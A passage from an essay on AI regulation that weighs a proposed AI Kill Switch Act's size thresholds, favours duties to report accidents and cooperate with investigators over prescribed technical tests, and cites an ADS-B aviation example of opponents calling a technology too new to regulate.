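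Mandates can also protect large companies from small rivals that cannot afford to comply. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. These limits spare small companies, but they would also exempt a dangerous new model that had not yet earned anything.

The objection is much stronger against rules that prescribe a technical test than against a duty to report accidents and cooperate with investigators. Governments can require reports before they know the right safeguard, and the reports would help them find it. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the three outside investigators, calls the breach a major warning that might be the last. That is a personal opinion, but waiting for a clearer warning is risky if the next accident could be much worse.

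Opponents can also keep calling a technology too new to regulate long after it comes into use. In February 2026, Representative Sam Graves argued against requiring ADS-B In on aircraft partly because he considered ADS-B an "emerging technology". Air traffic controllers in Alaska had been using ADS-B since January 2001, according to AVweb.
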